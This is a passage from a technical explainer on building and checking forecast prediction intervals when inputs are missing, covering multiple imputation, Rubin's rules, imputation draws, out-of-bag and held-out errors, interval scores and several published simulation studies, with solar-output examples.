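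The forecaster can instead simulate the interval by adding many random noise values to the forecast from each completed input, pooling the results and taking the 2.5% and 97.5% points. In this case, with many draws, the interval runs from about 141 to 339 and covers 95% of outcomes. It is 13% shorter than the normal interval.

Pooling needs many draws, however, because it leaves out Rubin's correction. The pooled values have an average variance of σ² + (1 − 1/B) × V, while the error variance is σ² + (1 + 1/B) × V. With five draws in the linear example, these are 2.15 and 2.73. Zhou and Reiter (2010), in *A Note on Bayesian Inference After Multiple Imputation*, found the same effect when estimating a proportion. They generated 50 yes-or-no values, deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of them and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Pooling worked well with 100 completed datasets but tended to give overly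 narrow intervals with five and, to a lesser extent, with 20.

They also tested a shortcut that practitioners sometimes use, computing an interval from each completed dataset and averaging the endpoints. It was unreliable at every number of imputations. For forecasts, it fails because it leaves out the spread between them. Each completed input gives an interval of its own forecast ± 1.96σ, so averaging the endpoints gives f̄ ± 1.96σ. In the linear example with five draws, this interval covers about 76% of outcomes, which is worse than filling in the single best guess.

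Solar output can't be negative, but a normal interval can extend below zero. If the evening forecast is 30 kilowatt-hours with a total standard deviation of 30, the normal interval runs from −29 to 89. Pashmchi and colleagues also tried a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance, which allows only positive values and gives an interval of about 1 to 111 for this forecast. In their experiment the gamma intervals had lower coverage than the normal ones, so they suggest using the normal interval and cutting it off at zero. This doesn't reduce coverage, because output is never below zero.

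### Where the forecast is centred

Averaging over draws also changes the point forecast. Theorem 3 of Josse and colleagues gives conditions under which this average is the best possible forecast. Let f(x) be the true average outcome for a complete input x. The theorem assumes that the noise is independent of both the inputs and the missingness pattern, and that the chance of each pattern depends only on inputs that are always observed. Under these assumptions, for every incomplete row, the average of f over the distribution of the missing inputs given the observed ones equals the average outcome given everything the forecaster can see, including which inputs are missing.

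The proof uses the fact that, among rows with the same pattern of missing inputs and the same observed values, the average outcome is the average of f over the missing inputs. Because the pattern depends only on observed inputs, those missing inputs have the same distribution as in complete rows with the same observed values. The imputations are drawn from that distribution.

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many draws. Averaging only a few can be less accurate than a single good fill. In the squared-input example, the bias from filling in the mean adds 1/144 to the expected squared error. Averaging over B draws removes that bias but adds V/B, where V is 4/45, so the average is more accurate only when B is at least 13. For a linear model, the best single guess adds no bias, so the draws never improve the point forecast. A forecaster could then centre the interval on the best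 guess and use the draws only to estimate V.

The theorem fails if the missing values differ systematically from observed ones in ways the record doesn't explain. When a logger cuts out above some output threshold, the draws come from hours with lower output, and both the centre and the width of the interval are wrong. The theorem also fails when the fact that a reading is missing helps predict the outcome, as when one fault stops both the logger and the panels. Even draws that match the lost reading exactly can then lead to a bad forecast. Drawing more values doesn't fix either problem.

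The theorem also requires a model that has learned the relation for complete inputs. A model trained with a fixed fill such as −999 learns to forecast incomplete rows from that value. If the forecaster then fills the gaps with realistic draws, the model treats the row as complete and does not use what it learned about gaps. Josse and colleagues note that when values are missing completely at random, a developer with plenty of data can train on the complete rows alone.

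### What the draws must satisfy

The draws have to be random. An imputation model that returns its best guess gives the same value every time, so all B forecasts are identical and S² is zero. Developers usually compare imputation methods by how closely the filled values match deleted ones, which makes methods that average, such as the nearest-neighbour average, easy to mistake for good ones. Van Buuren points out in *Imputation is not prediction*, another section of his book, that this comparison favours methods that can't produce multiple imputations.

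The imputations also have to be drawn from the right distribution. Van Buuren writes that when λ exceeds 0.5, the imputation model affects the final result more than the analysis of the completed data does. In the example, λ is 0.63. If the imputation model gave X₁ a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the estimate of V would fall from 1.44 to 0.64. Näf recommends checking the distribution by deleting known values, drawing several imputations for each, and scoring the whole set of draws against the true value. In his test case, the two methods that fill in a prediction ranked last.

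An imputation model's parameters are estimates, so strictly the draws should reflect their uncertainty too. Van Buuren's *How to generate multiple imputations* does this by using a slightly different regression line for each draw. Näf warns that Rubin's rules tend to understate the variance for methods that skip this step. This understatement matters less for forecast intervals, because with thousands of training rows the parameter uncertainty is usually small compared with σ² and V.

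When several inputs are missing, the forecaster has to draw them jointly, so that the errors in the drawn values are correlated the way the real errors are. Suppose two missing inputs have equal weight in the model, each has remaining variance v (after weighting), and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their sum is v + v + 2 × 0.5 × v = 3v, but separate draws are uncorrelated and give 2v. If v is half of σ², the interval reaches 2.77σ instead of 3.10σ, and coverage is 92%. The shortfall grows with the length of the gap. For six missing hours with equal weights and the same correlation between every pair, the variance of the sum is 21v, but separate draws give 6v. Coverage then falls to about 75%, even though each draw came from the correct distribution for its own hour.

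Separate draws can also make the interval too wide. If the two inputs have opposite weights, as when a model forecasts from the change between two readings, the true variance is v, but separate draws still give 2v.

Pashmchi and colleagues draw each missing hour separately, using only that hour's irradiance. This is harmless if irradiance explains everything that neighbouring hours have in common. Dust on the panels, heat or a partly failed inverter would shift output in the same direction for several hours, and separate draws would miss that. The simplest remedy is to copy the whole block of missing hours from one similar day. Another is to draw the hours in order, each conditional on the values already drawn.

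### Sampling from similar records

The solar study draws its imputed values with a method analysed separately in *kNNSampler* (Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa, 2025). For a missing output, the method finds the k recorded hours with the most similar irradiance, picks one at random and copies its output. If five such hours produced 210, 255, 262, 270 and 303 kilowatt-hours, averaging them fills in 260 every time, whereas kNNSampler returns any of the five with equal probability. The method is a version of the hot deck that the Census Bureau was using in the 1970s, applied several times. Because it copies real readings, it never produces an impossible value such as a negative output.

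The choice of k matters more than it does for averaging because the k values must represent a whole distribution. With five values, the variance around their own average is, on average, only four-fifths of the true variance, and their average also differs from the true one. The paper proves that the copied values converge to the right distribution if k grows with the number of records n, but more slowly than n. With a single matching variable, k should ideally grow in proportion to n to the power 2/3, so eight times as many records call for four times as many neighbours. In practice, the method chooses the k that gives the smallest squared error when each recorded value is predicted from the average of its neighbours. Pashmchi and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion suits averages and that one based on distributions would be better.

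They tested kNNSampler on 67,698 pairs of solar output and irradiance readings, taking random subsets and deleting 30% of the outputs at medium irradiance. They compared the filled values with the deleted ones using the *energy distance*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With 60,000 pairs, it was 0.15 for kNNSampler and 4.6 for the average of five neighbours. In simulations with asymmetric noise, however, the typical error of individual filled values was higher for kNNSampler, at about 2.7 compared with 2.1 for the neighbour average. The coverage of intervals built from the k neighbours' values approached the nominal levels of 80%, 90% and 95% as the sample grew. Those intervals were for the missing reading, and the paper does not settle how well the method serves a later calculation such as a forecast.

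All of these tests matched on one variable. With many variables, "similar" depends on how the developer measures distance, and close matches become rare. The method also needs recorded hours that resemble the missing ones. If the logger fails whenever snow covers the panels, the developer has no suitable hours to copy. The proof allows the missing item to be a list of numbers, so a developer could obtain joint draws by copying a block of consecutive hours from one donor.

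### Gaps in the training data

The outcome helps to impute a missing input. If a training row has an unusually high outcome, its missing X₁ was probably high too. Leaving the outcome out of the imputation does more harm than using it, although Josse and colleagues describe its use as controversial, since it seems circular to fill in inputs using the variable they will later predict. In the linear example, suppose that 30% of training rows lack X₁ completely at random, and the developer draws the missing values from X₂ alone. In those rows, the drawn X₁ has no connection with the outcome beyond what X₂ already explains, so a linear regression gives X₁ a weight of 1.4 instead of the true 2.

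The table compares ways of filling gaps in the training data. In every case the forecaster uses many random draws at forecast time. The correct half-widths are 1.96 for complete rows and 3.06 for rows that lack X₁.

| Fill for the training gaps | Weight on X₁ | Half-width, complete rows | Half-width, incomplete rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess from X₂ | 2 | 2.35 | 3.32 |
| Random draw from X₂ | 1.4 | 2.58 | 3.06 |
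| Random draw from X₂ and the outcome | 2 | 1.96 | 3.06 |

Filling gaps with the best guess gives the right weight, but the errors in the filled training rows inflate the estimate of σ², so the interval counts part of V twice. With random draws based on X₂ alone, the errors happen to cancel on incomplete rows, but the intervals on complete rows are much too wide and the forecasts are less accurate. Including the outcome in the imputation gets both the weight and σ² right. Pashmchi and colleagues also draw missing outputs from irradiance alone in the training data, so some of this dilution probably affects their models.

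At forecast time the draws must be based on the observed inputs alone, but the imputation models used for training and forecasting should still agree. One way to ensure this, which Josse and colleagues describe, is to fit a joint normal distribution to the inputs and the outcome in the training data, then derive from it the distribution of the missing inputs given the observed ones. They point out that this can be hard in practice because many imputation programs return only a completed table, without keeping a fitted model that the forecaster could apply to a new row.

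### Draws and decision trees

The spread between forecasts depends on how the forecasting model responds to its inputs. A decision tree divides the inputs into ranges, called leaves, and gives the same forecast everywhere within a leaf. Suppose one leaf covers all last-hour readings from 180 to 320 kilowatt-hours. Draws of 200 and 300 then get the same forecast, so S² is zero, even though the actual output would differ by about 100 kilowatt-hours between the two cases.

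The interval need not be too narrow when S² lacks the variance within a leaf. The tree ignores differences within a leaf for complete rows too, so an estimate of σ² for that leaf includes this variance, provided it comes from rows that the tree did not see in training. A tree with small leaves follows its training data closely, so its training errors understate σ². A single σ² for all leaves can also be too small for the leaf in question.

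A random forest averages hundreds of trees that split the inputs at different points, so the draws usually fall in different leaves in at least some trees, and the forecasts differ a little. In the solar experiment, the random forest had the lowest coverage of the four models under the normal intervals, both with one fill and with several. Pashmchi and colleagues estimated σ² from training errors, which may explain more of the low coverage than draws sharing a leaf does, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

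## How coverage is measured, and what else lowers it

For T test cases with outcomes y and intervals running from l to u, the formula for empirical coverage is

coverage = (1/T) × Σ 1(l ≤ y ≤ u),

where 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage below the nominal level can come from badly centred intervals as well as from narrow ones. Coverage above it means that the intervals are wider than they need to be, which has a cost too. A grid operator who plans for the lower end of such an interval pays for reserve power that is almost never used.

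### Sampling error

Measured coverage is an estimate. If the true coverage is p and the T test cases are independent, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/T). Pashmchi and colleagues set aside 1,650 hours for testing. If those hours were independent and p were 0.95, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points, so chance could plausibly explain a measured coverage of 94% but not one of 92%.

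Consecutive hours are not independent, though. When the model fails to predict a bank of cloud, several outcomes in a row can fall outside their intervals. If the correlation between misses k hours apart is ρᵏ, then T hours carry about as much information as T × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,650 hours are equivalent to 550 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.9 points. With ρ = 0.89, they are equivalent to about 100, the standard error is 2.2 points, and even a measured coverage of 91% is compatible with sound intervals. A forecaster can roughly gauge the problem by computing coverage separately for each week and seeing how much it varies.

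Comparisons between two methods on the same hours are more precise. If one method's interval always contains the other's, the difference in coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the wider interval but outside the narrower one.

### Why one figure is not enough

Overall coverage can match the nominal level even when intervals fail in particular situations. In the earlier example, pooled errors gave 95.0% coverage overall but 80.6% on incomplete rows. Measuring coverage separately for each pattern of missing inputs can reveal such failures, but the samples are small. If 5% of 1,650 hours have a gap in their inputs, that is about 82 hours, and the standard error of their measured coverage is 2.4 points even if the hours are independent. Individual patterns have fewer hours still, so the forecaster has to group them, preferably by whether an influential input such as the latest reading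 is missing.

Easy cases can hide failures in the same way. A solar plant produces nothing at night, so an interval that includes zero contains the actual output in every dark hour. If half the hours are dark, overall coverage of 95% means 90% coverage in daylight.

Checking coverage at several nominal levels tests the shape of the forecast distribution. For the plant whose lost reading was either 200 or 300 kilowatt-hours, the 95% normal interval covers 98.4% of outcomes. The 50% interval runs from about 201 to 279, between the two clusters of outcomes around 190 and 290, and covers only 36%. Both intervals use the correct variance, but the outcomes aren't normally distributed.

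Misses above and below the interval also need separate counts, because a 95% interval should normally leave 2.5% of outcomes on each side. Suppose dust has gradually reduced a plant's output, so every forecast is now too high by half a standard deviation. Intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations still cover 92.1% of outcomes, only slightly short of 95%, but 7.2% fall below the lower end, nearly three times the intended share, and only 0.7% fall above the upper end. The operator scheduling reserves is exposed to the low outcomes.

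Forecasters can raise coverage just by widening every interval, so *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020), a text on epidemic forecasts, recommends judging intervals by width as well. Intervals should be as narrow as possible while covering about the intended share of outcomes.

### The interval score

The *interval score* combines width and misses in one number, with lower scores being better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) splits it into three parts. For an interval from l to u at the nominal level 1 − α, the score is

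The interval score of a (1 − α) forecast interval from l to u, when the outcome is y, is its width (u − l), plus (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or plus (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u.

At the 95% level α is 0.05, so each unit by which an outcome misses the interval adds 2/α = 40 to the score, as much as 40 units of width. Moving the upper end out by one unit adds 1 to every score and subtracts 2/α from the score of each outcome beyond it, which lowers the average score as long as more than α/2 of outcomes lie beyond it. The average score is lowest when exactly α/2 of outcomes lie beyond each end, so a forecaster cannot improve it by deliberately reporting intervals that are too wide or too narrow.

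Suppose two forecasters issue the same 20 hourly forecasts, one with intervals of ±60 kilowatt-hours and the other with ±100. Eighteen outcomes are within 60 of the forecast, and the other two are 65 away.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±60 | 90% | 120 | 40 × (5 + 5)/20 = 20 | 140 |
| ±100 | 100% | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The wider interval covers more outcomes but scores worse, because the narrower interval missed the two extra outcomes by very little. If those two outcomes had been 90 away, the narrower interval's penalty would have been 120 and its score 240, and the wider interval would have scored better.

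In the linear example with X₁ missing, the interval that ignores the missing-input variance V extends 1.96 on either side and has an expected score of 10.2. The correct interval extends 3.06 on either side, so it is more than 50% wider, but it has a lower expected score of 7.3. Scores are in the units of the outcome and depend on how hard the cases are, so they can only be used to compare methods on the same cases. They also don't show whether coverage is right, so a study should report coverage as well as the score.

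### When the outcome is missing too

A forecast can be scored only if the outcome is known, and a fault that removes inputs often removes outcomes as well. Pashmchi and colleagues compute coverage only over hours whose output is observed. If the inputs go back 24 hours, a week-long outage therefore adds none of its own 168 hours to the count. Only the 24 hours after it have both a known outcome and at least one missing input, and they are mostly milder cases. The first of these forecasts lacks all 24 output readings, and the last lacks only the oldest. Nearly every forecast during the outage would have lacked all 24, but only one hour in the results represents that situation.

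A researcher who deliberately deletes readings still has the originals and could score the forecasts for those hours. When the outcomes are really missing, those hours can't be scored. If the chance of losing an outcome depends on its size, as with a logger that overheats on bright days, coverage over the remaining hours may differ from coverage over all hours, even when every input is complete.

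### Too narrow with complete data

A forecaster's 95% intervals can cover less than 95% of outcomes even when no inputs are missing. Chatfield's general reasons, that fitted models are wrong and the world changes, apply to any model. A more technical cause is the choice of errors used to estimate σ. The simplest choice is the *training residuals*, the errors a model makes on the cases it learned from. Because the model has adjusted to those outcomes, these errors tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases.

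In linear regression with n training cases, p coefficients and noise variance σ², the average squared training residual is σ² × (1 − p/n), whereas the variance of the error on a new case, for normally distributed inputs, is σ² × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)). With 100 cases, intervals built from training residuals and designed for 90% coverage therefore cover about 88% of outcomes with 5 inputs, 81% with 20 and 59% with 50. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, simulated such intervals with 5 to 200 inputs. Once there were as many inputs as cases, the regression fitted every training outcome exactly, so the residuals, the interval's width and its coverage were all zero.

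The standard formula corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n and adding a term for the error in the coefficients. The correction matters little in large samples. With 48 inputs and about 6,600 training rows, roughly the size of the solar experiment, uncorrected 95% intervals from a plain linear regression would still cover 94.8% of outcomes.

Thousands of rows do not have this effect for a random forest. Each tree is trained on a *bootstrap sample*, n cases drawn at random with replacement from the n available. The chance that a given case is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 36.8%. *Confidence intervals for the random forest generalization error* (2021) gives the same figure. The other 63.2% or so of trees were trained on the case's own outcome.

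If the trees grow until each leaf holds one case, every tree trained on a case returns its outcome exactly. Only the other 36.8% of trees make an error, so the forest's training residual is 0.368 times its error when that case is left out of training. A ±1.96σ interval based on such residuals covers about 53% of new outcomes. With five different cases in each leaf, the case's own outcome has much less weight, so the factor is about 0.87 and coverage is about 91%. The shortfall therefore depends on leaf size, which developers choose for accuracy rather than for realistic residuals. Nearest-neighbour forecasts have the same flaw because each training case is one of its own nearest neighbours, as Barber and colleagues point out.

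### Errors on cases the model has not seen

A random forest can avoid this with little extra computation. The *out-of-bag error* of a case is the error of the forecast averaged over only the trees that were not trained on it. Ramosaj and Pauly (2018), in *Consistent Estimation of Residual Variance with Random Forest Out-Of-Bag Errors*, proved that the variance of these errors approaches σ² as the data grow, provided the forest approaches the true relation. In smaller samples, the variance also includes some of the forest's own error. They offer corrections for this, but a forecaster has reason to leave that error in, since a new forecast contains the same kind of error. *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals* (2023) proves lower and upper bounds on the coverage of out-of-bag intervals for stable forests, meaning those whose forecasts barely change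 when one training case is removed.

The general alternative is to train the model on part of the data and build intervals from its errors on the rest, called *held-out errors*. Barber and colleagues cite proofs that these intervals reach the nominal level for any model, as long as the held-out and new cases are interchangeable. The guarantee is for average coverage, and reaching the nominal level for each missingness pattern takes additional steps, such as Zaffran and colleagues' deliberate deletion.

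| Source of the error spread | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Training residuals | Slightly too small with many cases per input; the textbook formula corrects them | Can be far too small when leaves are small; no simple correction |
| Errors on left-out cases | Requires refitting without each case, or a shortcut formula; unreliable when p is close to n | Out-of-bag errors, available from the trained forest |
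| Held-out errors | Sound for any p, but fewer cases remain for training | Sound, with the same loss of training cases |

Barber and colleagues also tested the options on real data: crime rates in American communities, comments on blog posts, and use of medical services. They trained ridge regressions (linear regressions that shrink the coefficients), random forests and neural networks on 200 cases at a time and aimed for 90% coverage. Intervals from training residuals covered less than 90% in some settings. Refitting the model without each case in turn gave coverage very close to 90%. Intervals from held-out errors did reasonably well but were sometimes much wider.

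Time series need more care because consecutive cases are not interchangeable. In the solar set-up, the inputs for consecutive hours share 46 of their 48 values. A tree trained without the noon case was probably trained on the 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. cases from the same day, so out-of-bag errors can also be too small. Holding out a later stretch of the record for testing avoids this.

### Benchmarks without missing inputs

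Out-of-bag intervals with a nominal level of 80% did well in a simulation by Berkowitz, Altman and Loughin (2025), in *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals*. Its 108 settings varied the number of training cases (300, 1,200 or 2,500), the number and type of inputs, how much of the outcome the inputs explained, and whether a few inputs or all of them mattered. Each setting had ten training sets, each with 1,000 test cases. Because the researchers had generated the data themselves, they could calculate the exact probability that each interval would contain its outcome, which removes most of the sampling error from the coverage estimates.

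They compared out-of-bag and held-out errors with *quantile forests*, which take the ends of the interval directly from the outcomes in the leaves. They also tuned quantile forests for coverage.

| Method | Average coverage | Range across data sets | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bag errors | 80.0% | 72.9% to 87.2% | 3.51 |
| Held-out errors | 79.9% | 68.4% to 88.9% | 3.56 |
| Quantile forest, default settings | 80.3% | 69.8% to 90.4% | 3.65 |
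| Quantile forest, tuned for coverage | 79.8% | 70.8% to 88.6% | 3.58 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 1.2, so intervals based on the true relation would have needed a width of only 3.08. The out-of-bag intervals were 14% wider on average because they also allowed for the forest's own error. Coverage still fell as low as 73% for individual training sets. Berkowitz and colleagues acknowledge that normal noise of constant size favoured the methods based on errors, which give every case an interval of the same width. The cases were also independent, unlike hourly readings.

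Giving every interval the same width is inefficient when the noise varies from case to case. *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation* (2019) compares that approach with one that estimates a separate error distribution for each case. In almost half the data sets, the second approach gave narrower intervals with higher coverage.

Results were much worse in a benchmark by Lai, Subhan and colleagues (2026), *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Hypertension Prevalence and Mean Total Cholesterol in Chinese Men*. They forecast two annual series, with 30 and 39 values, one, two and five years ahead. They imputed nothing, and each model used only values up to the year of the forecast. The table pools all the statistical and machine-learning models that produced intervals.

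| Series | Years ahead | Outcomes | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 1 | 9 | 54.5% | 65.2% |
| Hypertension | 2 | 8 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Hypertension | 5 | 5 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Cholesterol | 1 | 18 | 59.2% | 67.8% |
| Cholesterol | 2 | 17 | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| Cholesterol | 5 | 14 | 32.4% | 44.1% |

The samples are tiny, and up to 12 models share the same few outcomes, so the exact percentages mean little. With five outcomes, even perfect 95% intervals would cover all five only 77% of the time. But one failure is too large for chance to explain. For cholesterol five years ahead, the most accurate model was exponential smoothing, which weights recent values most heavily, and its 95% intervals covered none of the 14 outcomes. They extended about 0.001 on either side of the forecast, while the model's typical error was 0.007. Lai and colleagues had built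 these intervals from training residuals, which for this kind of model are errors one year ahead, and errors five years ahead can be much larger.

### Separating missing inputs from other causes

Low coverage in a study with missing inputs therefore doesn't show that the missing inputs caused it. Running the same model, with the same estimate of σ, on the same test cases with every input present separates the causes. If 95% intervals have 90% coverage in that run and 80% after some inputs are deleted and filled in, the deletion accounts for ten percentage points of the shortfall, and the other five have another cause. Multiple imputation can be expected to restore only the ten.

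Without this run, a good result is ambiguous too. In the linear example, suppose training residuals put σ² at 0.5 instead of 1, while a poor imputation model puts V at 1.94 instead of 1.44. The total variance for incomplete rows is still 2.44, so their coverage is 95%, but coverage on complete rows is only about 83%. In the solar experiment, the forest's coverage stayed near 85% even with multiple imputation, and the cause is unclear because the paper gives no result for complete data. Researchers who delete readings themselves can make the comparison because they still have the complete record. For records with real gaps, the closest substitute is coverage on the rows that happen to be complete, which may be easier or harder to forecast than the rest.

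## Controlled studies on simulated and deliberately deleted data

In a controlled study, researchers know the missing values because they generated the data or deleted part of a complete record, so they can measure the error of each filled value and the coverage of the forecast intervals. If they generated the data, they also know σ² and the true relation, so they can calculate how wide a correct interval would be.

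Such a study cannot show whether real gaps behave like deleted ones. Researchers usually delete scattered values at random. If 30% of the readings in a solar plant's 24-hour window disappear independently, the chance that all 24 are missing is below one in a trillion, yet a communications fault that lasts a day produces that pattern. Scattered gaps also leave neighbouring readings to impute from, which keeps the missing-input variance V small. Researchers can imitate values missing not at random by deleting high values more often than low ones, but they have to choose how much more often, and they can't work out the right amount from a record with real gaps.

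### Random forest intervals on imputed inputs

The effect of missing inputs on forecast intervals was still "mostly unknown" when Ramosaj, Tulowietzki and Pauly (2022) simulated it for random forests in *On the Relation between Prediction and Imputation Accuracy under Missing Covariates*. They generated training sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 cases with ten normally distributed inputs. The outcome followed a linear, polynomial or sine relation, or a rule that switched between two formulas depending on the third input. They combined these four relations with five correlation structures for the inputs, deleted 10%, 20% or 30% of the input values completely at random, and repeated each setting 1,000 times.

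The researchers filled each gap only once, because some of their imputation methods cannot supply valid multiple imputations. One of these is missForest, which predicts each incomplete input from the others with a random forest and repeats the process until the values settle. Two variants replace the forest with boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct the remaining errors. All three return a best guess, whereas MICE, a widely used program that they ran in three versions, models each incomplete input in turn and draws a value at random.

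On each completed training set they built six kinds of 95% interval.

| Interval | Coverage on complete data | Effect of missing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast plus the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the out-of-bag errors | Close to 95% | Small change |
| Forecast ± 1.96 × spread of the out-of-bag errors | Close to 95% | Small change |
| The same, with a weighted estimate of the spread | Too low | Rose towards 95% |
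| The same, with a correction for the limited number of trees | Too low | Rose towards 95% |
| Quantile forest | Too low | Rose towards 95% |
| Linear regression formula | Less accurate than out-of-bag intervals | Still less accurate |

Every kind of interval became longer as the missing rate rose. For the two out-of-bag intervals in the top rows, Ramosaj and colleagues write that coverage "slightly suffered", but also that it was slightly larger at larger missing rates, so it was probably above 95%, not below it.

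These intervals were not overconfident despite single imputation, because some of the errors behind them came from rows with filled inputs and so already contained V, as in the earlier example with pooled errors. The paper does not specify whether the test cases had gaps. If they were complete, the intervals were wider than necessary, which would explain the slight rise in coverage.

The design also limited how much missing inputs could reduce coverage. Ramosaj and colleagues set σ² equal to the variance that the inputs produce in the outcome, so V could never exceed σ². In the linear relation with independent inputs, V averages 0.3σ² when 30% of the values are missing. Intervals from an ideal linear model that ignored V would still cover about 91% of outcomes. V is usually even smaller when the inputs are correlated, because the observed inputs help predict the missing ones.

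If the same ideal model took its error spread from the imputed rows, its intervals would extend 2.23σ on either side of the forecast and cover about 95% of outcomes overall. But because one input has a coefficient of 7, far larger than the others, coverage would be about 92% for rows that lack this input and 96% for the rest. Ramosaj and colleagues report only overall coverage, so their results can't confirm this difference. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) reports a simulation with a nominal level of 90%, in which one method covered 89.8% of outcomes overall but 94.0% of those with every input present.

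Intervals that were too narrow on complete data had better coverage as more values went missing, probably because the missing values widened them and so offset part of the original shortfall in width. In a quantile forest, for instance, the outcomes in each leaf vary more when the inputs are less informative, which widens the interval.

The choice of imputation method hardly affected interval length. Imputing with XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, gave the best coverage on average, missForest gave slightly shorter intervals, and the version of MICE that assumes normal errors came close to both. If each repetition tested one new case, the measured coverage for a single setting has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so differences this small may be due to chance.

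### Whether the draws have the right spread

Forecasters who use multiple imputation depend on the spread of the draws. Hossain and Milani (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether six imputation methods estimate that spread correctly. They took five complete numeric datasets, ranging from 178 wines with 13 measurements each to 20,640 housing records with 8, standardised each column, and deleted values under all three missingness mechanisms. They measured uncertainty by the variation between five runs of each method with different random starting points. For some methods they also drew repeatedly from a single trained model, or trained the model to output a variance.

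They then built ranges for the deleted values at nominal levels of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and counted how many true values fell inside. The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps between nominal level and coverage:

calibration error = (1/11) × Σ |coverage(q) − q|, summed over the eleven levels q.

The table shows their description of calibration next to the average absolute error of the imputed values, in standard deviations, with 30% of values missing completely at random. The errors are averaged over the five data tables, except for TabCSDI, which was so slow that they ran it on only three.

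| Method | How it fills gaps | Average error | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIWAE | Neural network with hidden variables | 0.48 | Good, in some variants better than MICE |
| SoftImpute | Assumes a few factors explain the whole table | 0.52 | Worst; ranges far too narrow |
| OT-Impute | Adjusts fills until random subsets of rows have similar distributions | 0.55 | Mixed |
| MICE | Regressions with random draws | 0.67 | Best overall |
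| GAIN | Two neural networks trained against each other | 0.70 | Poor; ranges too wide |
| TabCSDI | Neural network that turns noise into plausible values | 0.97 | Good on the wine data, mixed on the energy data |

SoftImpute had the second most accurate imputed values but the worst calibration, whereas MICE had the best calibration despite large errors. SoftImpute computes one best answer, so repeated runs give nearly the same value. The variation between runs measures how unstable the computation is, not how far the true value may be from the imputed one.

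Imputed draws with the wrong spread make a forecast interval the wrong width. In the earlier linear example, 2 × X₁ + X₂ + noise with X₁ missing, the plausible values of X₁ have a standard deviation of 0.6. The results below are for many correctly centred draws with other standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the draws | Half-width of the 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same value every time) | 1.96 | 79.0% |
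| 0.4 | 2.51 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 (correct) | 3.06 | 95.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.04 | 99.0% |

SoftImpute barely varies between runs, so it comes close to the first row. GAIN produces ranges that are too wide, so it errs in the direction of the last row.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful draws either. Suppose an imputation model ignores X₂ and draws X₁ from its whole distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its ranges for X₁ have exactly the right coverage across all rows, and the forecast interval covers 95% of outcomes, but that interval extends 4.38 on either side instead of 3.06. MICE may have come close to this on a table of 569 cancer cases, where its average error was 0.91. Filling in the mean of a standardised normal variable gives an average error of only 0.80. Part of MICE's error comes from drawing at random, which misses by more than a best guess does, but 0.91 is still high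 for a table with 30 columns to impute from.

A single calibration error can also hide problems. It counts ranges that are too narrow the same as ranges that are too wide, weights the 50% level as heavily as the 90% level, and pools all the columns. On the energy data, TabCSDI's ranges were too narrow for columns that were easy to impute and too wide for hard ones, and such errors can offset each other in the total.

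Most methods did worse when the chance of deletion depended on the deleted value itself. On a table of 1,055 chemicals, the average error of MICE rose from 0.33 with values missing completely at random to 0.52 with values missing not at random. Hossain and Milani found that calibration generally worsened too. They did not make forecasts from the imputed values, so the effect on forecast intervals is calculated, as in the linear example, rather than measured.

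### A normal model for data that are not normal

The wrong imputation model can also put the interval in the wrong place. Song (2026), in *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research*, simulated experiments in which some participants drop out before researchers record their outcomes, so the outcomes are missing rather than the inputs. The aim is an interval for each dropout's treatment effect, the difference between that person's outcome with and without the treatment.

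In the main simulation, the average effect is close to 0 for most people but close to 4 for those whose first two characteristics both exceed about 0.5. Song compared three methods, including multiple imputation with Amelia II, a program political scientists often use. Amelia assumes that all the variables together follow a normal distribution, which implies straight-line relations between them. Its 95% intervals had poor coverage at every sample size from 500 to 5,000 people, whether the characteristics were uncorrelated or had a correlation of 0.9. A conformal method, which bases its intervals on held-out errors, reached 95% coverage.

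Amelia's intervals were the shortest of the three, but their average length was close to the ideal, 5.54. Intervals of that length can miss often only if many of them are badly centred. A straight-line model overestimates the effect for many people whose true effect is near 0 and underestimates it for those near 4. Adding participants doesn't change the shape of the model, which is consistent with coverage staying poor when the sample grew tenfold to 5,000.

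Song's second reason is that Amelia does not adjust for differences in characteristics between dropouts and people who stay. Those differences matter here because the model is wrong. The simulated dropout depended only on recorded information, so a correct model fitted to the people who stayed would also have been correct for the dropouts.

A forecaster who imputes inputs faces the same risk. Near sunset, a normal imputation model for a solar plant's last output reading would draw some negative values. If output levels off at high irradiance, a straight-line model would draw values that are too high on the brightest days. Rubin's rule accounts for the spread of the draws but not for a shift in their centre.

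### Accuracy as a yardstick

Many comparisons of imputation methods measure only accuracy. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, used records of 886 children on ventilators in a San Francisco intensive care unit. About 18% of the values were missing. The researchers filled these gaps, mostly by interpolation, and then deleted values from the completed table to create 300 incomplete datasets for each of two outcomes: whether the child could breathe without the tube 12 hours later, and the child's blood pressure four hours later. The datasets covered five missingness mechanisms and three amounts of missing data, from about 10% to 36%.

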